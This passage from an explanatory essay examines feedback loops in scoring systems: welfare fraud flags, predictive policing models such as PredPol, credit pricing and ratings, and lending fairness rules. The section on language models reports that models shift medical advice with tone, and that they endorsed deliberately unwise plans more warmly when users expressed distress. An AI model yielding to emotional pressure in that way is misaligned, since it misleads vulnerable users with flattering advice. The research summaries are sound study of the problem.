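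According to Brussee, China's central authorities stated in 2019 that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. In December 2021 they also restricted the kinds of behaviour the system could include. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* reports that pilots using points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires had ended or become voluntary. Some cities may have been slow to comply, since Meritown introduced deductions for not wearing a mask during the pandemic.

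SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes a survey in which 49% of respondents supported surveillance of protests and petitions for social credit records, compared with 75% who supported it for misbehaviour on trains.

### Failure to cooperate

Welfare agencies can also mistake a problem with paperwork for a refusal to cooperate. Knowles and colleagues retell Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana, where an automated system cut off thousands of people who were entitled to benefits. The agency told them the reason was "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". A missing signature could be enough for this label, although it doesn't show whether the person was willing to cooperate. The Indiana case does not show that anyone lost benefits for being angry or complaining.

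Small signs like these matter most when an agency worries much more about paying dishonest claimants than about refusing honest ones. Suppose it considers a wrongful payment nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It will then pay only claimants it thinks are at least 90% likely to be honest. If a claimant at 92% complains, and dishonest claimants complain 1.5 times as often as honest ones, the odds that the claimant is honest fall from 11.5 to 1 to about 7.7 to 1. That is a probability of 88%, so the agency refuses to pay.

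Knowles and colleagues argue that systems built to avoid misplaced trust are prone to this oversensitivity, and that their owners find it hard to notice. If an agency already believes that many claimants are cheating, numerous refusals will look like proof that the system works.

### Do language models respond to distressed wording?

Health care providers already use language models to sort patients' messages, so an agitated tone could affect a decision even if nobody chose tone as an input. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), using 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed the wording or formatting but kept the medical facts, then asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. They made some messages "colourful" by adding exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really", and others "uncertain" by adding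 hedges such as "maybe".

Models often give different answers to the same message, so the table shows the increase, in percentage points, over the result when the researchers reran the original message. It covers advice on whether patients should look after themselves at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed either way | Advice switched to home care | Advice wrongly switched to home care |
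|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, and most of the switches to home care went against clinicians' judgement. But typing in lower case, which does not express distress, moved patients towards home care more than uncertain language did. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as general brittleness and do not claim that any particular change will reliably reduce care. They did not test anger or complaints, and GPT-4 and the other models they tested are now several generations old.

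The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. In the paper, that range covers changes in advice in either direction, and switches to home care rose by about 4.6 points on average.

Tone may affect human readers less than it affects models. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* after giving similar rewritten messages to 36 medical students and four models, but their measure makes it hard to judge. They used mutual information, which is high when the answers to the original messages predict the answers to the rewritten ones, and it can't be high if the answers hardly vary. The models almost never recommended self-management, so their figure for that question would have been low even if the rewriting had changed none of their answers. The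 students recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often, so the models were not withholding care overall.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested anger, fear, sadness and three other emotions. They put one emotional sentence before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, and accuracy usually changed very little. The effects varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, stronger wording such as "extremely angry" made only a modest further difference. This suggests that anger doesn't generally make models worse at answering questions, but a model that answers exam questions correctly could still treat an angry claimant less generously.

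### When complaining works

Sometimes the person who complains gets more help. A housing office may send a plumber to a tenant who rings every day before it helps a quieter neighbour with a worse leak. If the office also scores need by counting calls, the neighbour will seem to need less help. A call can also get the tenant's leak fixed sooner but add "abusive" to their file.

Language models can respond more favourably to users who express distress. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) had simulated users ask for support for a risky plan, such as leaving a job to write full-time with about $75 a month in writing income. One version gave only the facts, and another added expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation. On a scale from 0 to 100, distress raised the models' endorsement of the plan from 18.6 to 31.5. The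 increase was significant for five of the six models, but Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change.

The experiment used only three scenarios, and the difference may not come from tone alone. In the writing scenario, the distressed user also said things like "I can only breathe when I write", which is partly a reason for wanting the job. The experiment also doesn't show that distress gets people more help, because the models became more encouraging about plans that the researchers had designed to be unwise, and they could not grant a loan or arrange a repair.

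### When a bad record is fair

Hostile conduct and missed shifts can contain real information. In the housing example, suppose that 45% of unreliable payers shout after a refusal, compared with 30% of reliable ones. Shouting then raises the chance that a refused tenant is an unreliable payer from 80% to 86%, so the office would be right to give it some weight. An office that ignored the effect of its own refusals would give it too much weight and put the chance at 96%.

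Some conduct matters regardless of its cause. A clerk who is threatened needs protection even if the office provoked the tenant, but the office can provide it by sending two people on the next visit, without moving the tenant down the repairs list.

Deliveroo also had a reason to care about missed sessions, since an absent rider cannot deliver food. It argued that the booking system helped riders as a whole because others could take cancelled sessions, and the court did not object to rewarding early cancellation. But the court did object that riders had no way to justify an absence, even with proof of a legally protected reason. The drawback of allowing such excuses is that the company would have to keep records of who was ill and who was on strike.

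### How much of the loop has anyone measured?

The Deliveroo case covers more of the loop than the others. It shows how an absence lowered a rider's statistics and how those statistics controlled access to shifts, but not what riders did after losing shifts. They may have become angrier and missed more sessions, given up, or made sure not to miss another.

Testimony in the case suggests that the ranking discouraged protest. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, told the court that when the unions proposed a strike, riders said they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. If such riders did not strike, their reliability stayed high, and the company would not have seen the grievance in its data. This is second-hand evidence from one side of a lawsuit, but it suggests the opposite of a loop in which each penalty provokes more protest.

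A penalty could also last without any further change in a rider's behaviour. If reliability were the share of booked sessions attended over the last 14 booked days, with one session a day, missing one day would lower a perfect record to 93%. A rider who then worked six days a week would clear the missed day in just over two weeks, while one who could book only one day a week would need 14 weeks. The court did not calculate this, and the real formula may have worked differently.

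Other research covers separate parts of the loop. Some surveys found more distress among people the police had stopped, though the Zurich study did not. The experiments with language models tested how wording affects an answer, but did not use the answer to decide what happened to the same person next. Knowles and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that people whom systems repeatedly treat as untrustworthy may become demoralised and behave in ways that lead other systems to treat them the same way.

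None of these studies follows the same people from a refusal, through their reaction and the new record, to the next decision. Even if each step were common, the whole loop could be rare. Suppose half of an office's refusals lead to a protest, clerks record half of those protests, and half of those records lead to another refusal. Only one refusal in eight would then lead to another this way. The share would be higher if clerks watched people with low scores more closely, and lower if people kept quiet to protect their scores.

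## Does sending police to an area create the records that justify it?

The tenant who shouts and the rider who strikes lower their scores by their own actions, but an area's record can get worse even when nobody there changes their behaviour, as with the bus route where the company sent all its inspectors. Police forces run this risk when they use software to forecast where crime will happen. If officers go where the records are worst and add whatever they find to those records, the forecast may come to measure where they have patrolled.

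How serious this is depends on who notices the crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents tell the police about. People usually report a stolen car whether or not an officer is nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug possession, so it mostly enters the records where officers look for it.

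Much of the research concerns PredPol, a program that academics in Los Angeles adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and estimates the rate of crime in each box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the box's long-run rate, and the sum covers the earlier crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the estimate by θω, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. Officers get a map of the boxes with the highest estimates for their shift. The formula treats all crimes in its data alike, whether an officer discovered them or a resident reported them.

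### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To check the records against actual drug use, they estimated use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents with the city's demographic make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere in the city.

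The algorithm's daily forecasts for 2011 mostly picked places that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

This first result doesn't depend on a feedback loop, because a skewed record is enough to produce a skewed forecast. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in any box the algorithm picked, and they fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted boxes and the rest then grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. The simulation did not test whether patrols actually raise the count by 20%.

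The comparison with drug use has weaknesses too. A national survey may not reflect drug use in Oakland well, and police records can include dealing, which may be more concentrated than use. Lum and Isaac's article calls the records arrests, but they also included reports that led to no arrest, according to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) from HRDAG, the human rights research group where both worked. Some of the concentration may therefore come from residents' calls.

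Critics also objected that drug crime was the wrong test for PredPol. Isaac (2018) replied in *Human in the Loop* that the health survey made drug crime one of the few offences with an independent check. Isaac also cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues reduce the loop to a game of chance. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every day has three steps:

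1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The other area adds nothing that day, however much crime it has.

Suppose first that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area. If 60% of the balls are red, the officer spends 60% of days in A and makes about 60% of the new discoveries there. New balls are therefore added in about the same proportion as the old ones, so the split has no tendency to return to half. Chance shifts the split at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and it eventually settles.

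The final split is random, but its odds depend on the starting counts. If the urn starts with r red and b black balls, the final share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters r and b. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so in one run out of five one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, A's final share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. A long record therefore tends to preserve an old imbalance without making it much worse. An officer who chose the area by coin toss would eventually learn that both areas have the same crime rate.

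Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time. But if x is B's current share of the balls, its share of the new ones is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)),

which is larger than x unless x is 0 or 1. B's share therefore keeps rising, and in the long run all the patrols go to B.

The drift can be very slow. If each area starts with 100 balls, B's share will typically reach 60% only after the urn has grown about 72-fold, which would take one officer some 370 years. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when old records drop out and each new ball counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with two areas of Oakland, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Patrols in proportion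 to drug use would have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time, but over 1,000 simulated days that area's share of patrols moved towards 100%.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the patrols are for. If the only goal is to find as many crimes as possible, an officer should always go to B. Ensign and colleagues assume instead that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. By that standard, the residents of B are heavily over-policed because of a difference of one percentage point.

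### What resident reports change

Residents' reports come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that residents report crime at the same 10% and 11% rates, and that the urn gives equal weight to reports and discoveries. If x is the share of patrols that go to B, new balls for B arrive in proportion to 0.11(1 + x). The 1 stands for reports and the x for discoveries. New balls for A arrive in proportion to 0.10(2 − x). The split settles when B's share of the new balls equals x:

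0.11(1 + x) / (0.11(1 + x) + 0.10(2 − x)) = x

The solution is 53.6%, only about one point above the correct figure. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives the first area about 60% of patrols, rather than the correct 56.7%.

In these examples, resident reports remove most of the distortion, though Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some remains. But in their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of resident reports.

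The calculation also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect how much they report. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.5% rise in the reporting rate for household larcenies. The effect is small, but it means that reports can also contribute to the feedback loop. Reports can also give the wrong location for a crime. According to Isaac, officers in Burbank, California, complained that PredPol sometimes directed them to a police station after a surge in reports made there.

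### Correcting the records

To stop the runaway feedback, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the discovered crimes before they reach the software. They discard a larger share from areas that officers patrol more often. If 90% of patrols go to area A and the other 10% to area B, they discard each crime discovered in A with a probability of 90% and each crime discovered in B with a probability of 10%.

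The table applies this rule to 1,000 visits, with the same 10% and 11% rates.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The uncorrected records make A look about eight times as bad as B, while the corrected records match the true ratio of 10 to 11. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn appeared to converge to the right split, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it.

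Discarding 81 of A's 90 records wastes data. A force could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of its area's share of patrols, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The weighted totals are 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B.

Both methods require the force to know where its officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves. They also require some patrols in every area, because no weight can recover crimes from a place nobody visited. Both correct only for the number of visits, so if officers on patrol stop more people in A than they would in B, the corrected count for A will still be too high.

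### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests from a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. An early version of PredPol's algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. The officers did not know which had chosen them. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

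The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, however, they roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
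|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many crimes, so arrests per crime did not rise significantly anywhere. Brantingham and colleagues reasonably infer that the algorithm was better at finding where crime happened. But a system that learned from arrests would still have rated those boxes as much worse the next day.

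Across the three divisions combined, Black people made up 49% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. There were too few arrests to tell whether this gap arose by chance or reflects a real, moderate shift in who was arrested.

Isaac, who had co-written the Oakland study, reanalysed the figures using arrests per 100,000 residents of each ethnic group and found a significant increase for Black residents. But the statistical test he used is meant for counts, not rates, and Foothill's high rate for Black residents on the algorithm's days came from nine arrests, compared with two on the analysts' days. His better objection is that the trial counted arrests for all offences, when only about 11% of arrests in Foothill were for property crime, the kind the algorithm was forecasting.

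Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, according to the published article. Their stake in the outcome is a reason to want an independent repetition of the trial, although the trial was randomised and the stake doesn't make the results wrong.

The trial could not have detected a runaway loop. The algorithm learned from crimes that victims had mostly reported themselves, so extra arrests could not feed directly back into it. The two methods also alternated from day to day in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records over the months would have affected both. The trial also did not compare the algorithm with patrols that had no map, so it could not show whether the analysts' choices were already biased. It did not measure stops or searches either, although some studies have linked being stopped to harm.

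### Patrols that prevent crime

A patrol may also deter crime, which lowers the next count. The prediction is then partly self-defeating, like the hospital's readmission forecast.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied this in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes on the officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had seen with similar boxes that they had not, after allowing for each box's location and recent crime.

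Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by roughly 30%, or about three incidents per 1,000 box-shifts (one box for one shift). Crime did not appear to move to the neighbouring boxes. The estimate only just reached statistical significance, so the true effect could be much smaller. Jabri also had no data on where officers went.

Other records increased. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 box-shifts, when the average for a box on the map was about 0.5. Officers may have made these calls because they were close enough to hear the shots, or residents may have called because they expected a quick response. Traffic incidents rose too, though that result was weaker. In this jurisdiction, PredPol used the gunshot calls as an input but not the traffic incidents. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

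Arrests also became more racially unequal. In and around the boxes on the map, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not. Inside the boxes, traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise. The same patrols could therefore reduce crime and widen racial disparities.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to different uses of a crime forecast. Where a marked car patrolled the predicted areas, property crime was 31% lower than expected, and 40% lower over the next eight hours. Using unmarked cars or just telling officers about the forecast made no meaningful difference. This fits with deterrence, since people have to see a police car to be put off by it. But the predicted areas had so few crimes that the trial had little statistical power, and some violent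 crime results went the other way.

Patrols can lower the number of recorded crimes by deterring offences and raise it by detecting more of those that still occur. The number recorded is the number committed times the share recorded. If patrols prevent 30% of crimes, the recorded number will still grow if the share recorded rises by more than about 43%, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Victims already report many burglaries, so the share recorded has little room to rise and the count will probably fall. For drug possession, doubling the patrols might double the share recorded. The count would then rise by 40% even if the patrols had prevented 30% of the offences.

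The loop can reverse when patrols deter more crime than they add to the records. A box drops off the map because its patrols worked, loses them, and may then see crime return. This pattern is closer to the alternation between 0.6 and 0.3 in the person's score than to a runaway loop.

### Where area forecasting stands

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and that Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021. The article also notes that more departments than ever were using data-driven methods, a much wider category than area forecasting.

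Work on the subject continued in 2026. In July, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called predictive policing "among the most debated, and most frequently misunderstood" of the strategies in its series. The same month, the British Home Office published *The predictors of police demand*, a review of evidence for England and Wales. These publication dates don't show how many forces currently use forecasts to direct patrols.

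### Runaway feedback outside simulations

The largest collection of real forecasts gives only indirect evidence of a loop. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The predictions were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and more poor households. This broadly matched existing patterns of arrest, but the analysis does not show whether the software had made those patterns worse.

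The Markup also obtained arrest data from 11 of the departments. In the areas that PredPol flagged, arrest rates were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. If a prediction doesn't change the number of arrests, it can't start a feedback loop through arrests. But officers may have ignored the predictions. Only one department supplied more than a few days of data on how officers responded, and those data were too sparse to trust.

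A runaway feedback loop should also keep sending officers to the same places. In Jabri's jurisdiction, 1,924 boxes were on the original list at least once over about nine months. Nearly half were on it for fewer than six day shifts, and about 6% were on it for more than 100. So most boxes did not stay on the list, contrary to the urn model's prediction. The 6% that persisted could be the start of a runaway loop or just places with a lot of crime, and we cannot tell which from police records alone.

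None of these field studies shows that patrols sent by a forecast made later forecasts diverge steadily further from the true pattern of crime. The case for a feedback loop is strongest for offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, but the trials in Los Angeles and Philadelphia tested forecasts of other crimes. For burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, the evidence so far supports deterrence more than a loop.

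## Does treating someone as a bad credit risk make default more likely?

A lender that thinks an applicant is risky may charge a higher rate or refuse the loan, and a bad credit record may also keep the applicant from getting a job. Each of these could leave the person less able to pay their debts. Missed payments would then seem to confirm the lender's judgment. Researchers can study this effect more directly in lending than in policing, because a lender can set interest rates at random and see who repays.

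### Higher interest rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount if a borrower defaults, and only wants to break even. If 10% of borrowers would default whatever the interest rate, it has to charge 11.1%. But suppose instead that 10% would default at zero interest, and that every 10 percentage points of interest make another 2% of borrowers default. Charging 11.1% then raises defaults to 12.2%, so the lender has to charge more, which raises defaults again, until the rate settles at 14.9% and defaults at 13.0%.

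If every 10-percentage-point rise in the interest rate made another 5% of borrowers default, the lender could not break even at any rate. It would do best at 40%, but would still get back only 98% of what it lent. It would probably refuse these applicants.

The size of this effect is hard to measure. Lenders charge risky people more, so a higher default rate on expensive loans could reflect the borrowers' existing risk rather than the loans' terms. Offering rates at random doesn't fully solve this problem, because people with better options turn down expensive loans, and those who accept may be riskier to begin with.

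Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, found a way to separate riskier borrowers from borrowers whom the rate had made riskier. They worked with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. In 2003 it wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records, offering each a randomly chosen rate, and 4,348 of them took out a loan. The experiment then had two surprises:

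- After approving the loan, the lender gave 41% of borrowers a lower rate than the letter had offered. Among people who had accepted the same offer, any difference in default must come from the rate they actually paid. Among people who paid the same rate after accepting different offers, it must come from the kind of person each offer attracted.
- The lender promised 47% of clients that they would keep their low rate on any new loans for a year, as long as they repaid on time.

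The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The effects of the two interest rates are for each one-percentage-point increase in the monthly rate.

| Measure of default | Average | Rate actually paid | Rate offered | Promise of cheap future loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.5 (0.3) | −1.9 (1.0) |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.6 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.3) | −2.8 (1.1) |
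| Loans in collection | 12% | +0.1 (0.5) | +0.7 (0.5) | −2.5 (1.2) |

A higher interest rate may have caused some additional defaults, but the evidence is weak. Only the effect on months in arrears came close to statistical significance. The evidence that higher-rate offers attracted riskier people is no stronger. The promise of cheap future loans had a much clearer effect, reducing default by 13% to 21%.

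The discounts may have been too small to make much difference to what people could afford. They averaged 3.5 percentage points a month. On a typical loan of 1,000 rand, repaid in four equal instalments, that would cut each instalment from about 328 rand to 304, saving less than 1% of the typical borrower's monthly income. The rate matters far more on a large, long loan. On a 25-year mortgage of four times a household's annual income, going from 5% to 7% raises the payments from 28% of income to 34%. The South African result therefore doesn't show that expensive mortgages are harmless.

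Because the promise applied only to future loans, it can't have made the current loan cheaper. It must have given people a reason to try harder to repay, or to pay this lender before others. Someone lenders have given up on has no such reason. Knowles and colleagues argue more generally that people who get few chances to show they are trustworthy have less incentive to be so. The lending experiment gives this some support, although it tested the effect of adding a reward, not of taking one away.

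Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could deal with the price effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate. The lender could then see that a borrower is a 10% risk at one rate and a 13% risk at another, instead of treating the higher figure as a fact about the person. It would need data in which rates vary for reasons unrelated to risk, as they did in South Africa.

### Credit ratings that come true

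Companies have credit scores too, in the form of ratings from agencies such as Moody's. Some loan contracts raise a company's interest rate automatically if its rating falls. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models what happens when an agency tries only to be accurate but its ratings affect the interest rate the company pays.

In the model, a company's owners keep paying its debts until its income falls so low that they would rather stop. A lower rating raises the company's interest payments, so the owners stop sooner. This makes the company more likely to default, which makes the lower rating accurate.

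So more than one rating can be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gives a high rating to companies with less than a 5% chance of default. A company with a high rating pays little interest and has a 2% chance of default, but with a low rating it pays more and has a 10% chance. The agency would be right either way, just as the service in the worked example could correctly score the same person at 0.6 or 0.3. Manso calls the equilibrium with the highest ratings "soft" and the one with the lowest "tough". The soft one is better overall because fewer companies go bankrupt. In a numerical example from a 2011 version of the article, bankruptcy destroys about 10% of the value of a company's assets under the tough equilibrium and almost none under the soft one.

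A small piece of bad news can also greatly increase the risk of default. If a slump raises a company's chance of default under a high rating from 2% to 6%, the high rating is no longer accurate. The agency then downgrades the company, which raises the company's interest payments, and its chance of default might jump to 15%. People in the industry call this a "credit cliff".

Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. In December 2001, days after the energy company Enron collapsed, Standard and Poor's explained why it usually left contract terms triggered by a downgrade out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Moody's later began testing whether companies could survive the higher payments that a downgrade would trigger. Manso argues that failing this test isn't a good enough reason for a downgrade, because a higher rating might be just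 as accurate and would allow the company to survive.

In Manso's model, a small fee from the rated company is useful because it gives the agency a reason to be generous, which is what critics of such fees often complain about. The agency collects the fee only while the company survives, so when several ratings would be accurate, it will choose the most generous one (the soft equilibrium). The fee has to be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, or the agency may choose ratings that are too high.

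Competition between agencies can help or harm, depending on the loan contract. If the interest rate follows the lower of two ratings, a downgrade by one agency is enough to raise the company's costs, and those higher costs make the downgrade accurate and the other agency's rating wrong. Only the tough equilibrium survives under such a contract, while the soft equilibrium is the only one that survives if the rate follows the higher rating. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average.

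Some evidence supports parts of this model. When Moody's introduced finer grades in April 1982, companies' borrowing costs moved in the direction the new grades implied, even though the companies had not changed. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu found in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Credit ratings and investments*, that ratings strongly affected where people invested, mainly by changing what they expected other investors to do. Neither result shows that a downgrade has caused a default. The model has only one equilibrium if a company's interest payments are fixed, so the problem mainly concerns companies whose payments depend on their rating or that often have to renew their loans. Households that keep refinancing short-term debts may be in a similar position, but Manso doesn't model them.

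### Bad records and lost jobs

Some employers also check credit records. If a missed payment keeps someone from finding work, they may well miss more payments.

*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) uses a change in how Swedish credit registries deleted old records to measure how records of missed payments affect employment. Swedish law required the registries to delete these records after three years, but they waited until the end of the third calendar year, so a record from February stayed for much longer than one from November. From October 2003, after a computer upgrade, they deleted each record exactly three years after it was made.

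Someone who missed a payment in February 2000 therefore had a bad record for about three years and eight months, while someone who missed one in February 2001 had a bad record for only three years. The change made little or no difference to people who missed payments late in the year. The researchers compared the 2000 and 2001 groups, and used the people who defaulted late in each year to allow for other changes in the economy. Nobody in either group could have known about the new rule when they defaulted.

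Bos and colleagues estimate that an extra year with a bad record reduced employment by three percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. It also reduced borrowing, but by only a quarter as much as it reduced earnings.

The loss of earnings seems to come from employers' use of the records rather than from a lack of credit. Banks could see how many payments a person had missed, while employers could see only whether they had missed any. When the records disappeared, only people who had missed many payments were able to borrow more, but both they and people who had missed few became more likely to have a job, by similar amounts. If the jobs had depended on credit, those who had missed few should have gained little. Employers' inability to tell the two groups apart had probably made it harder for people who had missed only a few payments to find work.

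*Bad credit, no problem?*, an American study by Dobbie and colleagues, uses the fact that credit reports show one kind of personal bankruptcy, Chapter 13, for seven years and another, Chapter 7, for ten. When the Chapter 13 records disappeared, people's credit limits rose a lot and they borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages, but the study found a precisely estimated effect of zero on employment and earnings.

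The two results may not conflict. The Swedish records were three or four years old and covered any missed payment, while the American ones were seven years old and covered only bankruptcy. An employer may care less about an older problem. The Swedish study also looked only at people who had borrowed from pawnbrokers and had gone at least 20 months without another default. Many were already struggling to find regular work, and people like this have fewer other ways to impress an employer.

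Neither study traced the whole feedback loop. The Swedish one suggests that a bad record can make people poorer, and losing $1,000 a year presumably makes bills harder to pay. But the researchers did not measure whether keeping a bad record for longer led to more default.

### Refused applicants can't prove the lender wrong

Refusing a loan can also hide a scoring mistake without changing anyone's behaviour. The lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

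The South African lender normally refused half of all new applicants, so its repayment records don't cover them. About 30% of the first-time borrowers it accepted defaulted. If it had accepted everyone, the share who repaid could have been anywhere from about 35%, if all the refused applicants had defaulted, to about 85%, if all of them had repaid.

The lender is also more likely to discover that it has been too optimistic about a group than too pessimistic, because it sees who defaults on its loans but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and that it estimates a group's chance at 60% when the true figure is 85%. It will refuse them all, and its model will still look accurate on the loans it makes. Retraining won't help, because the new data contain nobody from that group. They can correct the mistake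 only if another lender lends to them and shares its records.

### Buying a better credit file

People who can't get a loan may try to improve their credit file. Some change their payment patterns, which can game the score or make them a better credit risk.

Paying to appear on someone else's account is a clearer case of gaming. In the United States, a cardholder can add another person to a credit card as an authorised user, and the card's history may then appear in that person's file. This helps people who share a card with a parent or spouse, but companies have sold places on strangers' cards. The company behind the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, at first planned to ignore all authorised-user accounts. It later decided to keep counting them and try to screen out the purchased ones. Ignoring them all would have been simpler but would also have lowered the scores of people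 with a good reason to be on the card.

Someone who buys a better score may also regret it, because the purchase doesn't make a loan easier to repay and a default will damage their record.

### When more lending lowers scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask when a loan helps the borrower's score and when it hurts. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

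75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A bank usually needs better odds than that. If a default costs it four times as much as it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. It will therefore refuse some people, those between 67% and 80%, whose scores would have risen on average if they had got a loan.

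Regulators might want to make the bank more generous to a disadvantaged group, but the effect depends on how they do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smaller group makes up 22% of the bank's applicants. Out of every 100 members, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. In the larger group, 80 out of 100 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 50% chance. The table shows what happens to the smaller group if the bank makes as much profit as each rule allows.

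| Rule | Loans per 100 members | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | +5.3 |
| Lend to the same share of both groups | 80 | −4.1 |
| Lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay | 40 | +10.9 |

The second rule does harm because the bank doesn't want to lose its good customers in the larger group. So it lends to 80% of each group, even though half of the borrowers this adds at the bottom of the smaller group's score range will default. If the smaller group made up 30% of applicants, those losses would be too large, and the bank would lend to 40% of each group instead. The smaller group's average score would then rise by 10.9 points under this rule too.

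Liu and colleagues prove that all of these outcomes are possible in general. Either kind of fairness rule can help or harm the disadvantaged group, and neither is always better for it. They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, lending at equal rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was more cautious and the same rule did not lower their average score. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the 75-point gains and 150-point losses.

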